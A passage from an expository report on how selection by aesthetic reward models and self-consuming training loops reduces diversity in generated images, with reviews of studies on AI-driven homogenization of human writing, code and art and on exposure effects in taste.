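| 2 | 56 / 44% | 68 / 32% | 78 / 22% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 59 / 41% | 76 / 24% | 87 / 13% | 1.5 |
| Very many | 62 / 38% | 82 / 18% | 92 / 8% | 1.3 |

A taste model can score millions of pictures, so automatic selection can come closer to the last row than a person choosing among four.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection raises the average reward as long as rewards vary. If the two styles have rewards of 0.5 and 0, the average in the last row rises from 0.25 to 0.46 over five rounds, while the variance falls from 0.063 to 0.018. Eventually all the remaining works have the same reward, and selection no longer raises the average.

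As in reward training, styles with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other, so a tie for the highest reward would preserve some variety. But exact ties are unlikely when a taste model calculates scores to several decimal places, and a style with even a tiny advantage displaces the others if the rounds continue long enough.

The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures, and they kept 2,500 for training. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds.

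Another reward was more like a quality filter. It rose with an image classifier's confidence, whatever the picture showed, so it wasn't designed to favor any kind of picture. The kinds still became steadily less equal in number, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A taste model meant to measure only quality could narrow a generator's subjects in the same way.

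### Adding real works

Adding real data, meaning works made without a generator, pulls the shares back toward where they started. The table continues the two-style example with users who choose from many pictures. In every round, the developer adds real pictures, split evenly between the styles.

| Real share of each training set | Final shares |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 / 0% |
| 10% | 88 / 12% |
| 50% | 61 / 39% |
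| 90% | 51 / 49% |

Even a little real data keeps the less popular style from disappearing, but keeping the styles nearly equal takes much more. In the test by Ferbach and colleagues that rewarded a classifier's confidence, training on two-thirds real data kept the ten kinds roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

The real pictures have to come from outside the selection process. If a filter lets through twice as many real pictures in the first style as in the second, the real data splits 67 to 33. When real pictures make up half the training data, the final shares are then 75 to 25 instead of 61 to 39. This affects developers who apply the same aesthetic cutoff to photographs and generated pictures.

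Keeping all earlier data also protects less against selection than against random error, because selection pushes in the same direction every time. If the developer starts with an evenly split set and adds an equally large set of selected pictures each round, the collection is 67 to 33 after five rounds. That is much better than 92 to 8, which it would take more than 400 rounds to reach. But the originals are a shrinking share of the collection, so the less popular style's share keeps declining.

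Choosing the right real pictures can reduce how many a developer needs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 to simulate users who liked airplanes, and aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 percent of the output each. When half of each training set was real pictures, divided evenly among the ten kinds, those four each ended up between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. When only a third was real pictures, but in a mix designed to protect the four kinds, each ended up between 8.4 and 11.3 percent. The designed mix cost about 7 percent more under the researchers' assumed prices, because pictures of the protected kinds were more expensive. A developer also has to know in advance which kinds need protection.

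Real data is less effective when attackers manipulate the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not correct a generator's drift in this case.

### When tastes differ or change

So far all the users have had the same rewards. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let users differ from a common reward by random amounts. Without real data, the generator still settled on the works with the highest overall appeal, so random disagreement doesn't protect a less popular style. A small change in the rewards could also change the outcome completely.

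Lasting differences between groups can protect diversity. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), each selection follows one of two rewards, picked at random in fixed proportions. The two rewards could represent the preferences of two groups of users. If the groups are equally large and have opposite preferences, the styles they prefer both survive without any real data.

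The result is less obvious when the groups are unequal. The next table applies the researchers' formula to a case where 60 percent of users prefer one style and 40 percent prefer the other just as strongly.

| Difference in reward for each user | Final shares | The minority's style disappears if the majority exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 / 9% | 62% |
| 1 | 72 / 28% | 73% |
| 2 | 63 / 37% | 88% |

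The majority's style is most overrepresented when preferences are weak, because users in the minority then often pick it, especially once it fills most of what they see. Users with strong preferences keep picking their own style even when it is rare. But the formula assumes that everyone chooses from many pictures, and someone who sees only four may not find any in a rare style.

Falahati and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The entropies they report correspond to an effective number of 5.4 kinds with five equal groups, 3.0 with two equal groups, 2.2 with two groups split 60–40, and barely more than 1 with a 70–30 split. In another test, when the favorites of two groups were too similar, the model ended up producing a compromise between them.

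A taste model can remove this protection by combining people's choices before selection begins. With the 60 and 40 percent groups and a reward difference of 0.5, the majority's style would win 52 percent of all votes in direct comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on those votes would score it about 0.1 higher than the minority's. If users select the pictures themselves, the minority's style settles at 9 percent. If the taste model selects from many pictures, that style declines more slowly at first, to 38 percent after five rounds, but falls below 1 percent after 50 and eventually disappears.

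Tastes may also change as people see more generated work. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, users' preferences moved 1 percent of the way toward the generator's average output in each round. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant instead when users initially preferred them. With 90 percent real data, the shares stayed nearly equal in both cases.

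These results don't show that changing tastes caused the collapse, since airplanes also took over in the experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, where preferences were fixed. Wei and colleagues found that the speed of adaptation mainly affected how quickly preferences changed. Their theory adds that a kind with a large enough early lead can become the permanent favorite, even if another kind would have won from a different start.

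### A picture and caption loop without a taste model

Generated pictures can also become more alike when nobody selects them or retrains a model. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the picture generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

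The researchers started with 100 prompts chosen to differ widely and ran each at seven temperatures, which control how random LLaVA's wording is, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. Its pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grand library, and finally to a luxurious red room.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions from all 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call the results "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made each step more variable but didn't prevent the drift toward these motifs. The pattern also appeared when they paired each of four picture generators with each of four captioning models and did 40 runs per pair.

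The count of 12 groups is only a rough measure of sameness. It came from a clustering method that divides any collection into groups, and some of the groups were broad, such as food and domestic scenes. When the researchers analyzed each temperature separately, they found more groups, usually 15 to 20. The recurring lighthouses and cathedrals are better evidence of convergence than the count. The study had no human comparison, and people might also converge if they repeatedly described and redrew pictures, as they do when they retell stories from memory.

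The loop contains no taste model, so some convergence must have another cause. A short caption leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills in the rest with something typical. Repeating this resembles cultural attraction, with typical scenes as the attractors. LLaVA's instructions to describe every picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have contributed, because such terms suit a stormy lighthouse better than a parking lot.

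In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training data, and so to what people like to photograph. A taste model could still have influenced the motifs indirectly, since developers used the LAION predictor to choose training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed at each step, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of generator. These figures concern the speed of change, not where the pictures end up. Running the loop with two generators that differ only in their aesthetic filter would show whether the filter affects the motifs.

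### How much generated work is in training sets

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much generated work current commercial training sets contain. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from at least four earlier generators in LAION-5B, which shows that generated work was already present in 2022 but not how common it was. MONET's developers are among the few who have disclosed the share of generated work, which was about 13 percent.

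Bot traffic can be a misleading measure of how much web content is machine-generated. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) quotes a figure of 51 percent for bots' share of web traffic, but this counts visits to pages, regardless of who made the content on them. The essay also points out that most companies have not disclosed how thoroughly they filter out generated work, and calls the evidence of collapse in released models mixed.

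Outsiders have trouble checking whether training data contains generated text. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect it and notes that earlier studies of model collapse gave no method for doing so in unlabeled collections.

Developers also add generated work to training data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes software for producing such data, cites a guide from the same year to generating trillions of tokens of training text. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on text from a few generators are more fragile than those trained on text from many.

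Even an accurate total would not show how people or taste models had selected the work. Two training sets could each contain 13 percent generated work, one with unselected output and the other with top-scoring output, and only the second would repeatedly favor the same taste. To estimate the effect on variety, researchers would need to know what developers and users rejected, but public datasets such as JourneyDB contain only the pictures that people kept.

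## What happens to people's work and taste, 2023 to 2026

Experiments show that some of the sameness in generated work carries over to what people make with AI. People who use AI tend to produce slightly more similar work than people who don't, although the individual works often get better ratings. There is much less evidence on whether AI changes what people like. Most studies compare using AI with not using it, so they can't separate the effect of taste models from that of other features of an AI tool, such as its training data.

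### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran one of the first large experiments, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third of the writers worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

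Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1 percent for novelty and 9.0 percent for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while those with high scores gained little.

Doshi and Hauser then compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories were 0.87 points more similar when writers could get one idea from AI and 0.72 points more similar when they could get five. These increases were small, since the scores of stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points. They are also compatible with the higher novelty ratings, because each rater read only six stories and could find one original without knowing that many others resembled it.

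De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among works by people who used AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average work made with AI is more similar to the others in its group than about 63 percent of works made without AI are to theirs.

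The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, contrasts improving public transportation with listing creative uses for a paperclip. In a few studies, people's ideas were still more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI, a result De Rooij and Biskjaer call preliminary. Most of the studies involved text, so the average is weak evidence about pictures or music.

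Using different chatbots may not help much. Dolan also describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. The models' answers resembled one another more than the people's did. The experiment included a human comparison of the kind missing from the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind, but it used standard verbal tests instead of requests for metaphors.

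None of these comparisons separates the effect of reward training from that of the rest of the tool, but *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2023) comes closer. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied than those written alone, while essays written with GPT-3 were not. The sentences people wrote themselves were just as varied when they used InstructGPT, so the loss of variety came mainly from the model's text.

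This is some evidence that post-training affects what people produce. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT on example answers as well as people's preferences. In the Tulu experiment on poems, training on example answers caused most of the loss of variety, so the essays can't show how much of the effect came from a taste model.

### Suggestions from another culture

An AI tool can also make different groups of people write more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favorite food, a festival and a public figure, and write an email asking their boss for leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions supplied about 53 percent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'.

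The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The significance test overstates how certain this difference is, because it treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent although there were only 472 essays and each appeared in many pairs.

In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. It was right 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5 percent when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time. The email tasks weren't about food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as which topics they chose.

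The suggestions often began with Western examples. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Most Indian participants ignored them. Five of 36 wrote about Christmas with AI, compared with three of 24 without it. Three chose sushi with AI, and none did without it. These numbers are too small to show a change in preferences.

The descriptions changed more clearly. In one essay written without AI, a participant described making Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. An essay written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Indian participants also used a wider vocabulary with AI, about as wide as the Americans'. So an essay's vocabulary could become more varied while the essays as a group became more alike.

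GPT-4o may write such general descriptions because the raters who helped train it preferred them, or because it learned them from English-language web pages. Comparing its suggestions with those of its base model would help separate these causes.

### AI-favored words in 34 languages

Published writing can show changes over years that experiments lasting minutes or hours would miss. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the originals. Forms of the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's 100,000 English endings, but near the start of only 16 human endings. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

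Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency in news writing rose by 15.1 percent on average, while a comparison set of words fell by 4.5 percent. The AI-favored words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The changes ranged from an 89 percent rise in Romanian to a 33 percent fall in Persian.

Part of the variation may come from changes over time in the mix of news sites collected, and the data don't identify each sentence's source. Use of some of the words was already rising slowly before ChatGPT. Juzek calls the findings correlational and doesn't claim that the languages are becoming more similar overall.

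Word counts can't show whether journalists have picked up the model's vocabulary or have published sentences it wrote. Speech is better evidence of a change in people, and Juzek cites studies that found similar shifts in unscripted spoken English.

The source of the model's own preferences is also unclear. Juzek suggests that shared post-training or mostly English training data could spread preferences from English to other languages. Models from different companies had only partly similar preferences. GPT-4.1 mini's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini.

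### Code that differs in approach but not in wording

Similar wording can express different ideas. To separate the two, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to solve the same data problem.

By May 2026, 91.9 percent of programs that set a random seed used the number 42. Programs that use random numbers often set this starting value to make their results repeatable. Programmers generally treat the value as unimportant, but many choose 42 because of a joke in the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of seeded programs using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Burtch estimates that the monthly rise then increased by 0.92 points, to about 1.2.

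For the rest of the code, Burtch used two measures of how much programs in the same contest differed. One compared the literal text, including variable names, and the other used an embedding designed to capture what code does. In a test on artificial programs, the embedding placed two programs close together if they used the same method with different names, while the text measure did so if they used the same names for different methods.

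After ChatGPT's release, the average distance in wording began to fall from about 0.78 by 0.0017 a month. At that rate, the total drop would be roughly 0.07 by mid-2026. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts converged most, while contestants' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. Wording also converged among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so the arrival of new contestants can't explain all of the change.

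Burtch found no significant change in approach. The distance between programs' approaches fell by an estimated 0.0007 a month, but the margin of error includes a fall as fast as the one in wording. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions a contest's programs cover, showed no sign of a decline. However, contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of AI-assisted programs, the distance fell by 0.017 in wording and 0.009 in approach. The evidence therefore suggests that approaches converged less than wording did, if they converged at all.

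Burtch's explanation is that people make some choices themselves and leave others to AI. A contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use without mentioning variable names. If people who use image generators likewise choose the subject but not the finish, a shared aesthetic reward could make their pictures look more alike without narrowing the range of subjects.

Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something others missed. In tasks where a typical answer is good enough, people may leave more of the approach to AI.

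### More art and a lower rate of novelty

Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee found that artists on one online art-sharing platform produced more pictures after they began using image generators, and that their peers responded to the pictures more favorably. According to Boston University's 2025 summary of *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, the average novelty of the artists' subjects and visual style fell, while the peak novelty of their subjects rose.

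When artists make more pictures, the number of unusual ones can rise while their share falls. Suppose an artist goes from making ten pictures a month, one with an unusual subject, to making forty, two with unusual subjects. The number of unusual pictures doubles, but their share drops from 10 to 5 percent. Viewers searching for something new can find more of it, but they have more pictures to look through.

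In a follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) compared artists who adopted AI with similar artists who didn't, using data on 31,076 people from August 2021 to December 2023. The researchers described each picture's subject in words and computed an embedding of the description. They then drew a boundary around each group's embeddings and counted the pictures that defined it.

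After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, the AI users' boundary grew faster than the other group's. It grew because they made more pictures, even though each picture was less likely to reach the boundary. At first, a few prolific artists were responsible for most of the growth. The share of pictures at the boundary made by the top tenth of AI users fell from nearly 35 percent before image generators appeared to about 23 percent by late 2023.

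The boundary reflects the most unusual subjects and doesn't show how crowded the middle is. Zhou and colleagues also excluded visual style because it depends on the generator and its settings, so their results provide little evidence about whether pictures of different subjects have the same glossy finish.

Filtering a model's training set does not seem to always narrow the subjects people choose. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained partly on filtered pictures, yet artists who used AI still extended the range of subjects on the platform. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people could adapt the open model to their own interests. Midjourney, which users couldn't modify, had no immediate effect when it came out earlier in 2022.

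### Liking what is familiar

If people make and share more pictures with a similar look, audiences will see that look more often. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. The effect can occur even when people don't remember the earlier encounters. Juzek suggests the effect may help AI-favored words spread, because familiar words are easier to process and come to seem more acceptable.

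In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting tested whether exposure also affects people's taste in paintings. He took 66 impressionist pictures that the painter Gustave Caillebotte had collected and paired each with a similar picture by the same artist. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found the 132 pictures reproduced 4,232 times in 980 books.

Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that appeared in more books, whether or not they recognized it. Children showed no such tendency. For example, Paul Cézanne's *The Hanged Man's House* appeared 165 times and the farmyard scene paired with it 30 times. In Cutting's first study, 65 percent of adults preferred *The Hanged Man's House*, compared with 28 percent of the children in a later study.

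Publishers may reproduce better pictures more often, so adults could be responding to quality. The children's choices are evidence against an explanation based on qualities that are obvious to everyone, but adults may notice things that children miss. Cutting also varied how often people saw the pictures and reported results consistent with an effect of exposure.

Exposure can also reduce liking. Aaron Meskin and three co-authors compared landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais with landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, people with more exposure to the pictures liked Kinkade's less and Millais's more. The researchers concluded that quality matters as well as familiarity.

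That conclusion needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the result. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tried some other supposedly bad paintings for further tests. The paintings "grew on" the researchers, who then dropped them because people were supposed to like bad paintings less over time. If researchers remove the bad paintings that people come to like with exposure, the remaining ones can't provide a fair test of whether exposure makes people like bad art less.

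Other experiments suggest that the effect is uneven. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* found that people gave artworks they had seen in an earlier session an average liking rating of 3.4, compared with 3.2 for new ones. In separate tests of each group, people with art training liked familiar portraits more than new ones, but untrained people showed no clear difference.

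Familiarity with some pictures changes taste only if it makes people like similar-looking pictures more. *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) found evidence of this. People rated some abstract paintings higher after a lecture with pictures of stained tissue samples, but not after a lecture without pictures on the history of a town. So people who often see glossy generated pictures might start to like other glossy pictures more, including ones made by people.

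People might also tire of the pictures that taste models favor. These models usually learn from a rater's choice between pictures seen for the first time, which doesn't show whether the rater would still like the winner after seeing a hundred similar ones. Viewers could therefore keep liking a picture that wins on first impressions, as with a Millais, or come to like it less, as with a Kinkade.

### Unlabeled pictures and the belief that a person made them

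No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing AI-generated pictures over weeks or months changes people's taste in other pictures. Most studies measure what people like at one moment, or how a label affects their judgment.

*Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that, without labels, viewers preferred generated artworks to paintings by real people in a similar style. It contrasts this with earlier research in which people tended to rate art lower when told a computer had made it. The preference could come from previous exposure to generated art, but the pictures might also have appealed to people who had never seen any.

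In *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026), 11,123 people judged whether a person had made each of 50 pictures and named a favorite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures, so choosing at random would have produced an AI-generated favorite 52 percent of the time. Among the people most negative about AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated favorite, compared with 60 percent of those most positive. The most negative group therefore chose AI-generated pictures only slightly less often than chance, and they were more likely than others to believe that their AI-generated favorite was human-made.

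For every picture in the test, people who chose it as their favorite were more likely to judge it human-made. They might have taken its beauty as a sign of a human artist, or liked it more because they believed a person had made it. The data don't show which. Either way, disliking AI art in principle does little to stop people from coming to like its look, because they often don't know which pictures are generated.

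### Avoiding the AI look

Some people seem to recognize AI style in writing well enough to avoid it. *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a growing tendency to avoid words and sentence patterns associated with AI, and attributes it to a desire to be distinctive. The article doesn't give figures for how common this is.

Juzek cites more direct evidence. Some of the best-known AI words became less common after researchers and journalists drew attention to them, while other words that language models favor kept becoming more common. Writers may be avoiding only the words they have heard about. But developers could also have changed their models, or users could have told chatbots not to use those words, so the decline doesn't prove that people now dislike them.

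The evidence for pictures is more commercial than experimental. Krea promoted its 2025 generator as an alternative to the AI look, which suggests the company expected some customers to want one. But people's idea of the AI look can lag behind what generators produce. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a tendency to assume that AI art is abstract, with artificial colors and regular shapes. It leaves open whether people learned this assumption from early generated pictures and whether seeing newer ones would correct it.

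Avoiding the glossy look might also not restore variety, because people who give it up may all choose the same replacement. If people who dislike polished pictures stop using image generators, developers may collect fewer of their votes, so the next reward model could favor polish even more.

### Reversed alignment

Developers use "alignment" to mean training a model to fit what people want. Guo and colleagues argue that people will adapt to taste models through reversed alignment, in which people's wants change to fit the model.

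Guo and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the private one, a user asks for blur, decay or grief, gets a polished picture instead, and gradually accepts that good pictures look polished. In the public one, polished pictures fill people's feeds until audiences treat them as normal. That taste then shapes new preference data, which developers use to train the next generator.

Their experiments support the first step, because some generators produced conventional pictures even when asked for unconventional ones. The experiments didn't follow users over time, so they provide no evidence of the later steps. No other study seems to have measured those steps directly.

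Prompts alone would be a poor test of whether people's taste has changed. Burtch cites research showing that people adapt their prompts as models change, and a user may stop asking for blur just because the generator can't produce it well. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to measure what people like separately from what they request. The table shows what different explanations predict for someone who has spent several months using a generator whose default style is polished.

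| Explanation | Requests for blur | Liking for blurred photographs by people | Requests after switching to a generator that handles blur well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed alignment | Fall | Falls | Stay low |
| The user has learned the generator's limits | Fall | Doesn't change | Recover |
| The user is tired of polish | Stay the same or rise | Rises | Rise |

Guo and colleagues' claim is plausible given that AI can influence people's opinions. Liu describes an experiment in which researchers secretly gave an autocomplete tool a positive or negative attitude toward social media. The tool affected what people wrote, and their views still differed in a survey weeks later. But the tool's suggestions expressed opinions that people could adopt, whereas a glossy finish doesn't give people a reason to prefer it.

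Ghafouri (2025) makes a related argument about language models in *The Variance Paradox*. Variety falls because raters reward typical answers and users accept fluent ones without looking for alternatives. Ghafouri expects variety to recover later if people actively combine standardized material from different fields, but not if they keep deferring to AI. Guo and colleagues' public loop has no such recovery, so measurements over several years could help show which account is more accurate.

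A test of reversed alignment would also have to separate a taste model's effect from the effect of using AI at all. Researchers could randomly assign people one of two versions of the same generator, one trained on an aesthetic reward and one not. Both groups would make the same number of pictures over a few months. Before and after, everyone would rate a fresh set of photographs and paintings made by people, including rough, dark and blurred ones. If both groups' tastes changed equally, the cause would be something other than the reward. If only the group using the reward-trained version came to prefer polish, that would be evidence that the taste model had changed their taste.

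The public loop is harder to test because it involves everyone's feeds. Researchers could ask new raters to judge picture pairs from an old dataset, such as the pairs Pick-a-Pic users judged in 2023. If the new raters favored polished pictures more often than similar raters had three years earlier, tastes would have shifted as Guo and colleagues predict. Changes in fashion and advertising could also shift tastes over three years, so researchers would need to check whether the shift was largest among people who had seen the most generated pictures.
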